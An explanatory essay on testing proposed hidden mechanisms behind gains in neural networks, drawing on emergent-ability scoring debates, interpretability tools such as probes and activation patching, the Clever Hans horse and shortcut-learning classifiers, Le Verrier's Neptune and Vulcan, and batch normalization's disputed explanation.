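# When a Trained Model Improves Without Explanation: Proposing and Testing Hidden Mechanisms

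## What it means to explain a gain by something inside the model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training procedure adjusts these until the outputs are right often enough. Nobody writes down the method the network ends up using, so its makers can measure that it has got better at a task without knowing how it does the task.

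For example, a language model with 6 billion parameters answered 1% of three-digit additions correctly, one with 13 billion answered 8%, and one with 175 billion answered 80%, though nobody had set out to teach the largest model to add. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) collect these figures in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

A gain is a rise like this in measured performance, relative to a stated baseline. A natural explanation is that the largest model has something inside it that does addition. That would be a hidden mechanism, a computation inside the model that someone proposes as the cause of the gain and that nobody can identify from the outputs. The proposal combines three claims. The first is that the gain is real, meaning that the model would also do well on new sums and that the score does not come from a faulty test or from contamination (test questions or answers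 in the training data). The second is that a particular change, here the extra parameters, caused the gain. The third is that a particular mechanism inside the model produces the gain.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. Testing the model on a thousand new sums could establish that the gain is real without showing what caused it. To attribute the gain to size, someone would have to train models that differ only in size, and such comparisons are rare. In the model families that Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the larger models had generally also used more computation in training. Even a controlled experiment on size would not show whether the large model adds column by column or has just memorised more sums. Finding a circuit for addition in the large model, meaning a set of connected components that together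 carry out an identifiable computation, would not be enough to explain the gain either. The small model may have the same circuit but fail because it parses the question incorrectly.

### Two faults that Lipton and Steinhardt named

Machine-learning papers have often conflated these claims. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists four recurring problems in the field's papers, two of which are relevant here.

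One habit that Lipton and Steinhardt criticized is passing off speculation as explanation. Their main example is "internal covariate shift", which the inventors of a training method called batch normalization used to explain its success. Later papers repeated this explanation as fact, although nobody had defined the term precisely enough to check it. Steinhardt admitted that one of his own papers had stated, without any experiment, that a large number of irrelevant features gives an attacker more room to fool a model. Lipton and Steinhardt still wanted researchers to speculate. They praised the paper that introduced dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, for keeping its comparison with sexual reproduction in a section labelled "Motivation".

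The other habit is failing to identify where a gain came from. A paper proposes several changes at once and reports the combined improvement, and readers conclude that all the changes were needed, when perhaps only one produced the gain and sometimes none did. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of published improvements in language modelling, originally credited to new network architectures, came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that researchers choose before training. With equally careful tuning, a standard network design hardly modified since 1997 performed best.

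A paper can name the wrong cause for a gain, or give a faulty account of how a method works, without doing both. In the case that Melis and colleagues examined, the scores had really gone up but the stated cause was wrong. With internal covariate shift, the account of the mechanism was faulty, whether or not the method helped training. Lipton and Steinhardt recommended ablation, which means removing or disabling one part of a model or training recipe to see how performance changes, but they also called it neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. If a model loses three points without a component, the component matters, but we still don't know how. Examining the task closely can be more informative. In one reading comprehension test they discuss, a single sentence of the passage was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required several sentences. A high score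 on that test is therefore no reason to propose a mechanism for combining information across a passage.

Their paper is an argument with examples, which they deliberately took from researchers they admired. They did not count how often either fault occurs.

### Why anyone proposes a mechanism, and when the proposal is testable

Researchers have to propose hidden mechanisms even though they can read and change every parameter of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that knowing every parameter is not enough to know the method the network uses. The quantities that matter to its computation are generally not single parameters or neurons, so researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles, and then look for them.

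Researchers argue for such a proposal by inference to the best explanation. They start from an observation, list the possible explanations, ask how strongly each would have led them to expect the observation, and provisionally accept the one that does best without extravagant assumptions. For the adding model, the rival explanations might include a column-by-column procedure, a store of memorised sums, better reading of the question, and contamination. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a model that had memorised sums should succeed on those that are common in the training text and fail on rare ones. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a model that uses a column procedure. Testing rare sums therefore distinguishes these two explanations better than any number of further successes on common sums.

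An explanation is better when it rules out more of the results that could have occurred. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation precise if it puts most of its probability on a small share of the possible outcomes. "The model has learned to reason" is imprecise because it would have fitted a score of 30% about as well as one of 80%. They also ask that an explanation be hard to vary, so that its proponents cannot save it from each bad result with a small change.

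This kind of inference can only choose from the list of proposed explanations, and the true one may not be on it. It also doesn't always single out one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at two seemingly valid explanations of the same model, with contradictory mechanisms. Checking the explanations against the model's outputs could not have shown which was right, since quite different computations can give identical answers.

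So the proposed explanation has to be testable inside the model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, require a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. This means a researcher has to name the parts involved, predict what happens when someone disturbs them, and state in advance which observation would count against the explanation.

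The following invented proposal meets the standard. A small language model with 12 layers (successive stages of computation) adds two-digit numbers and writes the tens digit first. Someone proposes that a group of neurons in layer 6 is a carry unit, active when the units digits add up to ten or more, and that the tens digit depends on it. If so, disabling the group should change the model's answer to 47 + 38 from 85 to 75 but leave its answer to 41 + 38 at 79, because that sum has no carry. If accuracy falls equally on both kinds of sum, the group is not a carry unit.

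### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. In the example, the probe would receive the activations of layer 6 and try to tell sums with a carry from sums without one. Success would show that the information is present in layer 6, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may ignore it.

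The logit lens shows when a prediction takes shape by applying the network's final output step to an intermediate state, which gives the words or numbers the model would predict at that point. For 47 + 38, it might give a tens digit of 7 after layer 5 and 8 after layer 7, which would be consistent with a carry unit between those layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a twelve-layer model that reads the letters A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, may enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. They warn that middle layers can store information in a format that the final step decodes incorrectly, and that this readout, like a probe's, is only a correlation.

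Ablation and activation patching intervene on the model instead of only reading its activations. Ablation, already described, tests whether the behaviour depends on the part. Activation patching tests whether the part carries the specific information that the proposal assigns to it. A researcher copies internal activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For example, the researcher could record the supposed carry unit during 47 + 38, which needs a carry, and copy its activations into a run on 41 + 38, which doesn't. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 89 instead of 79, because it adds a carry to the tens digit. Breaking a network can make it add badly in many ways, so it is unlikely to produce this particular error by accident.

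Interpreting any of these results requires a control, a comparison that differs only in the factor under test and shows whether the same result would have appeared anyway. For patching, the researcher could copy activations from 42 + 36, which has no carry, and the answer should stay at 79. For ablation, the researcher could disable other groups of neurons of the same size. The standard control for probes, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe scores 97% on real carries and 90% on random labels, most of the 97% reflects its own capacity to fit patterns.

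These interventions can test whether part of a model is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network carries no information specific to the input. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as one minus the ratio of the score with the part ablated to the normal score. They measure sufficiency as the score with everything outside the part replaced by neutral reference activations, divided by the normal score. Suppose the model gets 90% of its sums right normally, 36% with a proposed circuit ablated, and 72% with only that circuit working normally. Necessity is then 0.6 and sufficiency 0.8, and both need comparing with the values for random sets of components of the same size.

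Intermediate values like these are normal. Barez and colleagues put the usual share of behaviour that a circuit explains at 60–80%. Networks often have redundant routes to the same answer, so a part can do the work and still not be necessary, because another takes over when it goes. A part can also be necessary in an uninteresting way: disabling the layer that reads in the digits ruins addition along with everything else. Hence the further check of specificity, whether the intervention leaves other behaviours alone. (Interventions can also push a network into states that it never enters by itself, which muddies all of this.)

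A circuit that is necessary and sufficient for addition in the large model explains how that model adds. To explain why it adds *better* than the baseline, the researcher must also show that the circuit is missing, weaker or unused in the baseline.

### A jump that needs no new mechanism

The scoring rule may have produced the part of a gain that seemed to need a circuit to explain it, which is worth checking before looking for one. Language models write their answers in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, each is right with probability *p* independently of the others, and the test gives credit only if all 20 are right. Exact-match accuracy is then *p*²⁰.

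| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.98 | 67% | 0.4 |

Going from 0.70 to 0.80 raises accuracy by about one point, while the smaller step from 0.90 to 0.98 raises it by 55 points. Someone who saw only the middle column might conclude that a new ability had suddenly appeared near the bottom of the table, when the model had been improving steadily throughout. A small test makes this mistake more likely, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.08% will most likely score zero on 200 questions.

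The same arithmetic makes the opening example much less surprising. If we treat the answer to a three-digit addition as three equally hard, independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. Exact-match accuracy rose by some 6 points per doubling of model size between the two smaller models, and by 19 per doubling after that. Per-digit accuracy growth instead slowed from about 19 points per doubling to 13. This is rough, because digits that involve carries are harder, but it shows that the scoring rule can make slowing progress look like a takeoff. The gain is still real, and how the large model adds is still an open question, but there is no longer a reason to suppose that something special appeared between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

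Researchers have long disputed this point. Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, the score of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation and then jumped. Wei and colleagues themselves saw the problem with exact-match scoring. On six tasks, they measured how much probability models gave to the right answer and found that it rose at model sizes where the ordinary score was still flat. They still called the metric at best an incomplete explanation, partly because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

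Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, took the argument much further. They derived the formula behind the table and tested its consequences on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the outputs fixed but counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps turned into smooth curves. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities annotated in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This partly answers the point about classification, since a multiple-choice grade is all-or-nothing too. They conceded that tokens are not independent, but defended the formula as an approximation that matched the observed curves.

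Critics replied that a smooth metric can also mislead. Berti and colleagues point out that a model which answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a similar objection to the Brier score, a continuous measure of error that Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. If each question has four options and the right answers are spread evenly among them, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option averages 1.5. A model that always spreads its confidence equally averages 0.75, a much better score, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. The same paper also found that jumps on two knowledge tests persisted under continuous measures.

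By 2025 the debate had moved beyond whether sudden gains were real or illusory. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and runs that had not. The clusters remained when the team switched to a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them. But the probability of landing in the successful cluster mostly rose gradually with size. A curve drawn from one run per size, which is what most papers plot, can therefore jump just because the run at one size failed and the run at the next size succeeded. Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues review, looked at thousands of public models and found no sharp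 transition on any of twelve benchmarks, roughly as expected if averaging over many models blurs the individual jumps.

Barez and colleagues summed up the dispute in 2026, writing that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that it is an open question which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

At least one study has directly tried to explain a gain by something inside the model. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size and saved copies from throughout training. In a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Because probability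 is a continuous measure, exact-match scoring could not have caused the jump. They then took attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one, from the copy just after the jump and patched them into the copy just before it. Patching the 16 attention heads (the components that compute these patterns) with the largest individual effects recovered most of the gain.

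The older copy is the baseline, with the same architecture and seed but slightly less training, so the experiment addresses the gain and not just the finished ability. The result is good evidence that the new attention patterns were nearly sufficient for the jump in those models. The evidence that these 16 heads in particular are the mechanism is weaker, because the team selected them for their effect on the same prompt, and heads selected that way will tend to look effective.

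## Two older cases: a horse that seemed to calculate and a planet that was not there

Scientists proposed hidden causes for surprising observations long before neural networks existed. Two of these proposals are useful here because we now know whether they were right.

In 1904, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic in front of visitors to a Berlin courtyard. When someone asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped his right forefoot nine times and then ten. He also gave the factors of 28, worked out calendar dates and identified musical notes, and experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who had trained him for four years and charged nothing for the shows.

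The psychologist Carl Stumpf described this training in a supplement to Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), the main account of the investigation. Von Osten set up one wooden pin, said "one" and guided the horse's foot through a single tap, then did the same with two pins, and so on, rewarding him with bread and carrots. To teach addition, he hid three of five pins under a cloth, let Hans tap twice, then lifted the cloth and said "and three". When Hans began to solve sums he had never practised, von Osten concluded that the horse had understood numbers.

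Hans started as an ordinary horse and ended up giving von Osten the right answer about 90% of the time. The proposed hidden mechanism was arithmetic. Hans's success on new sums seemed to support this, because it counted against the rival explanation that he had memorised his answers.

### What the commission ruled out

People proposed many other explanations, including smell and thought-waves from von Osten's brain, but most critics suspected secret signals. This became harder to believe when Carl Georg Schillings, a well-known traveller in Africa who had arrived as a sceptic, got correct answers from the horse while von Osten was away.

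In September 1904, thirteen men, including Stumpf, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, met to decide whether the questioners were using tricks, by which they meant intentional signals. They divided von Osten's body between them, one watching his head, another his right hand, and so on. They saw no signals and declared there were no tricks. They added that they thought they could also rule out unintentional signals of the familiar kinds. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think.

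That didn't follow, because ruling out fraud removed only one explanation. One of the others, which nobody had yet described properly, was that the questioner unknowingly gave a signal that spectators couldn't see. Stumpf suspected something like this, but he expected a faint whisper because he couldn't believe that a horse would see movements that a circus manager had missed.

The commission also tried hiding information from the questioner. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and then von Osten came in and asked Hans to use it in a calculation. Hans usually tapped the original number instead of the result. This was still surprising, because von Osten didn't know that number either. Pfungst later suspected that Hans had responded to a bystander who knew it, but he could not confirm this.

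### Finding the cue

Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the decisive experiments that October and November. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not, and alternated between them so that a tired or stubborn horse would do badly in both. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated the problem with a questioner who knew the answer.

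| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

If Hans had been adding, the questioner's ignorance should have made no difference. Von Osten replied that the horse could tell when a questioner was ignorant, lost respect for him and played pranks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "hard to vary" requirement is meant to exclude this kind of explanation, since the horse's moods could be used to excuse any failed test.

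Pfungst next tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when the questioner was in view and 6% of 35 when he was not. (In another 11 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had managed to look.) Smaller blinders had given much less clear results. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he clearly couldn't see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 doubtful ones. Counting doubtful trials as blinded, a mistake earlier observers had made, would have given 53% and might have suggested that Hans didn't need to see anyone.

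These results showed that Hans needed to see someone who knew the answer, but not what the horse was looking for. Pfungst noticed that von Osten leaned forward slightly after asking a question and jerked his head up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the lean and stopped at the jerk. Pfungst later estimated from laboratory recordings of other people that von Osten's jerk was at most a fifth of a millimetre. He also tried to show with stopwatches that the jerk came before the horse's reaction, but only three of the six series with von Osten showed the expected order in more than half the trials.

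Pfungst settled the matter by making the movements on purpose. Lowering his head slightly was enough to start Hans tapping in 29 of 30 tests. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. He ran 26 tests of this kind, with similar results. The blinders had worked like an ablation, showing that the answers depended on sight. The deliberate movements worked like activation patching, because they produced a particular wrong answer that the proposal predicted and that a calculating horse would have had no reason to give.

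The cue also explained some odd errors. When Pfungst first questioned Hans, the horse got the number 2 right 92% of the time but the number 1 only 49% of the time, which would be strange if he were calculating. The difference makes sense if Hans was waiting for the questioner to relax, because people find it hard to relax right after they start concentrating. In the second half of these tests, the rate for 1 rose to 92%, and the rate for 7 rose from 53% to 96%. Von Osten, who had years of practice, got no such improvement over the same period. Pfungst had become better at giving the signal, at first without knowing what it was, while Hans had apparently learned nothing new.

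To find out whether other people made these movements, Pfungst played the part of the horse. He asked 25 people to think of a number and tapped with his hand until he saw a sign to stop. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, and none worked out what he was watching for. So there was no need to suppose that von Osten had cheated. He had rewarded the horse with carrots for stopping at the right number, and the horse could get them as reliably by watching the questioner as by counting.

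The Hans case shows that a correct answer to a new question can leave the mechanism unknown. The person standing next to Hans knew the answers to sums that were new to the horse. The case does not show that horses cannot count. Pfungst himself warned against generalising from Hans, and von Osten withdrew the horse before the experimenters had finished.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Pfungst could change what the horse saw. Astronomers trying to explain a planet's motion couldn't experiment on the planet, so they had to predict something else they could observe.

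In the 1840s, Uranus was not following its calculated path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law of gravitation was correct and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and he calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, received the prediction on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that same night, within 1° of the calculated place, or about twice the width of the full Moon. Le Verrier's calculated orbit had an average distance from the Sun of about 36 times the Earth's, when the true figure is 30, but luckily the error had little effect on the direction in which Galle had to look that year. The discovery confirmed that the planet existed, but not every detail of Le Verrier's calculation.

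Mercury presented a similar problem. The point in its orbit closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and the pull of the other known planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859, Le Verrier reported a further 38 arcseconds per century that he could not explain. Later astronomers revised this to 43. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit.

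That December he heard from Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, who had seen a small dark object cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier visited him, believed him and announced the discovery in January 1860. The planet became known as Vulcan. But Le Verrier's own estimate gave the object about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass, far too little to cause the anomaly. Astronomers searched for it for decades, and several reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In November 1915, Albert Einstein calculated that general relativity, his new theory of gravitation, accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds without any extra planet. There was no quantity in the theory that he could have adjusted to get this number. (Small asteroids may still orbit inside Mercury's path, but nobody needs them to explain its motion.)

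Both times, Le Verrier inferred that unseen matter was responsible, though a rival explanation was that Newton's law was slightly wrong. He was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury, but he could not have known this from the anomalies alone. If anything, his success with Neptune made Vulcan look more credible than the evidence justified. Other astronomers could distinguish the two cases by observation, because they saw Neptune at the predicted place night after night but did not find Vulcan when they looked for it.

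Even finding something near the predicted place may not confirm the explanation that predicted it. The American astronomer Percival Lowell proposed another planet to explain apparent remaining irregularities in the orbits of the outer planets, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto about 6° from one of Lowell's predicted positions. This seemed to repeat the success of Neptune's discovery. In 1978, the discovery of Pluto's moon Charon let astronomers work out Pluto's mass, which is about 0.2% of the Earth's. Lowell's planet needed to be about seven times as massive as the Earth, so Pluto was far too light to be that planet, and its discovery near the predicted position was a coincidence. Someone who finds a predicted circuit in a neural network should likewise check that its effect is large enough to account for the gain.

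### "Clever Hans" in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after the horse, when it gets the right answer from an accidental feature of the data. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined an image classifier that recognised horses well on a standard test. They traced its decisions to the pixels that contributed most and found that it often relied on a source tag in the corner of the picture. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" decision, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A second classifier with similarly high scores relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it.

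Retellings have made this example a little too simple. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), for instance, attributes the classifier's almost perfect recognition of horses to the tag. The tag did cause some decisions, but it cannot explain the whole score, because only about a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier also used horses with riders, as well as wooden hurdles and other riding equipment.

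A more recent case comes from medical recordings. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on only the speechless parts of recordings that researchers use to train detectors for illnesses that affect speech. They measured performance with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. For dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking, classifiers using one common set of audio features scored 0.90 on the silences and 0.87 on the full recordings. For depression, both scores were 0.74. For Parkinson's disease, however, classifiers scored lower on the silences than on the full recordings in both collections, with 0.46 against 0.74 in one and 0.65 against 0.75 in the other.

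The depression result is weaker than it looks. Of the 275 people in that collection, 209 were not depressed, so a classifier that ignored the audio and labelled everybody healthy would score about 0.66. The dysarthria collection has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing. As with a probe, a high score on silence shows only that the silence contains usable information. A classifier trained on full recordings might still be using the speech. Jouaiti and Ma examined one dysarthria classifier and found that it relied mainly on loudness, which depends on factors such as distance from the microphone. When they equalised the loudness and retrained the classifier, it relied on other properties of the sound and scored 0.83, against 0.82 before. The classifier had therefore used loudness as a shortcut, but could score as well without it.

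### Where the comparisons stop

Researchers can try to remove one sensitivity from a neural network while leaving the rest of it alone, which nobody could do with Hans's sensitivity to head movements. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and found that it treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. When they put the logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Pfungst could have run a similar experiment on Hans, but he could not have done the equivalent of their other step, removing the channels in an early layer of the model that responded most strongly to text.

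In other ways the astronomers had an easier problem. Le Verrier could calculate how Mercury should move under the pull of the known planets, subtract that from the observations and have 38 arcseconds left to explain. No theory predicts the score a network should reach without a proposed mechanism, so researchers have to train a second network without it as a control and hope that the two differ in nothing else. Everyone also knew what would count as finding a planet. A telescope would not show a planet in an empty patch of sky, but a probe can pick up patterns that the network never uses.

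## Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

Researchers agree that batch normalization helps, because they can train a network with and without it while keeping everything else the same. They have disagreed for a decade about why it helps. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), which introduced the method, proposed that it works by reducing internal covariate shift, the explanation that Lipton and Steinhardt criticized. Unlike a circuit for addition, this proposed mechanism operates while the network is learning, so testing it means interfering with training.

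### What the method does

At each training step, a network processes a small batch of examples, and the training algorithm computes a gradient, which shows how the loss (a measure of the network's error) would change if each parameter changed slightly. The algorithm then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

Batch normalization treats each unit of the network separately. The unit computes one number *x* for each example in the batch. The method takes the mean μ and the variance σ² of these numbers and replaces each *x* with

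*y* = γ · (*x* − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns along with its other parameters.

Suppose a unit computes 3, 9, 11 and 17 for a batch of four images. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the unit passes on −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. With γ = 5 and β = 10, it would pass on the original numbers, so the method does not restrict what the network can compute. Now suppose training changes the earlier layers, and the same images give 36, 48, 52 and 64. The mean is now 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so the normalized values are the same. Unless γ or β has changed, the next layer receives the same numbers as before.

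After training, the network may have to classify a single image, so it uses a fixed mean and variance estimated from the training data.

### The speed-up and its explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on Inception, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories.

| Network | Learning rate | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
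| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with a still higher learning rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Their headline figure, 14 times fewer steps, comes from the third row. Only the second row isolates batch normalization, and the speed-up there is 2.3 times. For the third row they also raised the learning rate, removed dropout, shuffled the training images more thoroughly and distorted them less, among other changes. Batch normalization accounts for some of the extra speed-up, because the original Inception failed to train at the higher learning rate. But the better shuffling alone added about a percentage point of accuracy.

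Ioffe and Szegedy based their explanation on covariate shift, a term from statistics for when a system receives inputs in use that have a different distribution from those it learned on. They applied the idea to each layer of a network, defining internal covariate shift as "the change in the distribution of network activations" that results from changes in the parameters during training. Whenever training changes the earlier layers, it also changes the inputs of the later ones, which then have to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy expected this to be worst with sigmoid units, whose output flattens out for large positive or negative inputs, leaving almost no gradient to learn from.

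Internal covariate shift is defined too loosely to measure. The definition doesn't specify which features of a distribution count, how to compare two distributions, or how much change is harmful. It is also unclear whether batch normalization removes the shift, because the values it outputs for each unit have mean β and standard deviation γ, and training keeps changing both.

To look for the shift, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network of sigmoid units to recognise handwritten digits and plotted how the inputs to one typical unit changed during training. With batch normalization, the distribution was much steadier and the network more accurate. But the method fixes the mean and variance before applying γ and β, so the inputs should have been somewhat steadier whether or not that caused the better accuracy. They also trained Inception with sigmoid units, which reached 69.8% accuracy with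 batch normalization and never exceeded 0.1% without it. They wrote that this verified the benefit of reducing internal covariate shift, but the result showed only that batch normalization helped, not that it helped by reducing the shift.

The same paper contained rival explanations. For example, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles *x*, μ and σ together and leaves *y* unchanged, so large weights can no longer make the activations explode. Ioffe and Szegedy left the exact effect on gradients to further study. Other researchers mostly remembered the explanation based on internal covariate shift. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), which proposed an alternative method, introduced the shift as an important problem that Ioffe and Szegedy had identified.

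### Putting the shift back

If batch normalization works by keeping each layer's inputs stable, making them unstable again should remove the benefit. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this with VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With their settings, batch normalization sped up training and raised test accuracy from 80% to 83%.

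They trained a third version with random noise applied after each batch normalization layer. At every training step, they drew a new shift between −0.5 and 0.5 and a new scaling factor between 1 and 1.25 for each unit, and applied them to all the examples in the batch, with slight variation for each example. If a unit's outputs had a standard deviation of 1, their mean could move by a full standard deviation from one step to the next.

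The noisy network trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much faster than the one without, although its layer inputs were less stable than in either of the others. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from learning at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter.

That last comparison is complicated because, in the noisy network, another batch normalization layer usually comes soon after the noise and can undo much of it. If a unit's output rises by the same amount for every example, each sum in the next layer shifts by a constant, which disappears when batch normalization subtracts the mean. The removal is incomplete because a nonlinear step comes in between. So batch normalization might still help by making a network tolerate shifting inputs. But Ioffe and Szegedy had claimed that layers learn faster when their inputs are stable, and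 the layers in this network learned about as fast with unstable inputs.

Santurkar and colleagues also defined the shift in a way that can be measured. For one layer's parameters at a given step, *G* is the gradient before the earlier layers are updated, and *G*′ is the gradient on the same batch after all of them are updated. The shift is the length of the difference, ‖*G* − *G*′‖. If it is zero, updating the earlier layers has not changed how this layer's parameters should be adjusted next.

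By this measure, VGG had as much shift with batch normalization as without it, or more. The contrast was greater in a second network, a stack of 25 purely linear layers trained on synthetic data. This network had almost no shift without batch normalization. Adding batch normalization made *G* and *G*′ nearly uncorrelated, yet the network learned far better.

Low shift can also mean that a network is hardly learning. *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) includes the extreme case, in which gradients vanish, the parameters stop changing and the shift disappears. Some of the extra shift in the normalized networks may therefore have resulted from their faster learning. Low shift is not enough for good training. The 2020 paper concluded that one should control the shift instead of eliminating it. This keeps the internal covariate shift hypothesis but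 changes its prediction.

### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalization helps by smoothing the loss landscape, in which each position is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. A gradient gives the slope only at the current position, so a long step is safe only if the slope stays similar along the way. On a smoother landscape the slope changes more gradually, so longer steps are safe.

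They called a loss landscape smooth if the loss and its gradient are both *L*-Lipschitz for a small *L*. A function *f* is *L*-Lipschitz if |*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)| ≤ *L*‖*a* − *b*‖ for all *a* and *b*, which limits how fast it can change. To test for smoothness, they moved various distances along the gradient at each training step and measured how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less with batch normalization.

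They also proved a bound for a single layer. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's outputs on the *m* examples in a batch, and let *g*_BN be the same gradient after someone inserts batch normalization behind the unit. With *x̂* for the normalized outputs,

‖*g*_BN‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖*g*‖² − (Σ*gᵢ*)²/*m* − (Σ*gᵢx̂ᵢ*)²/*m*)

The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would raise or lower the unit's output equally on every example, and the second is the part that would stretch or compress the outputs. Batch normalization cancels both kinds of change, as in the example with four images, so neither contributes to the new gradient. The bound is less helpful when σ is smaller than γ, because the factor in front then exceeds 1. Santurkar and colleagues reply that σ tends to be large in practice. The theorem compares two networks with identical weights at one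 moment, so it does not show that either will train faster.

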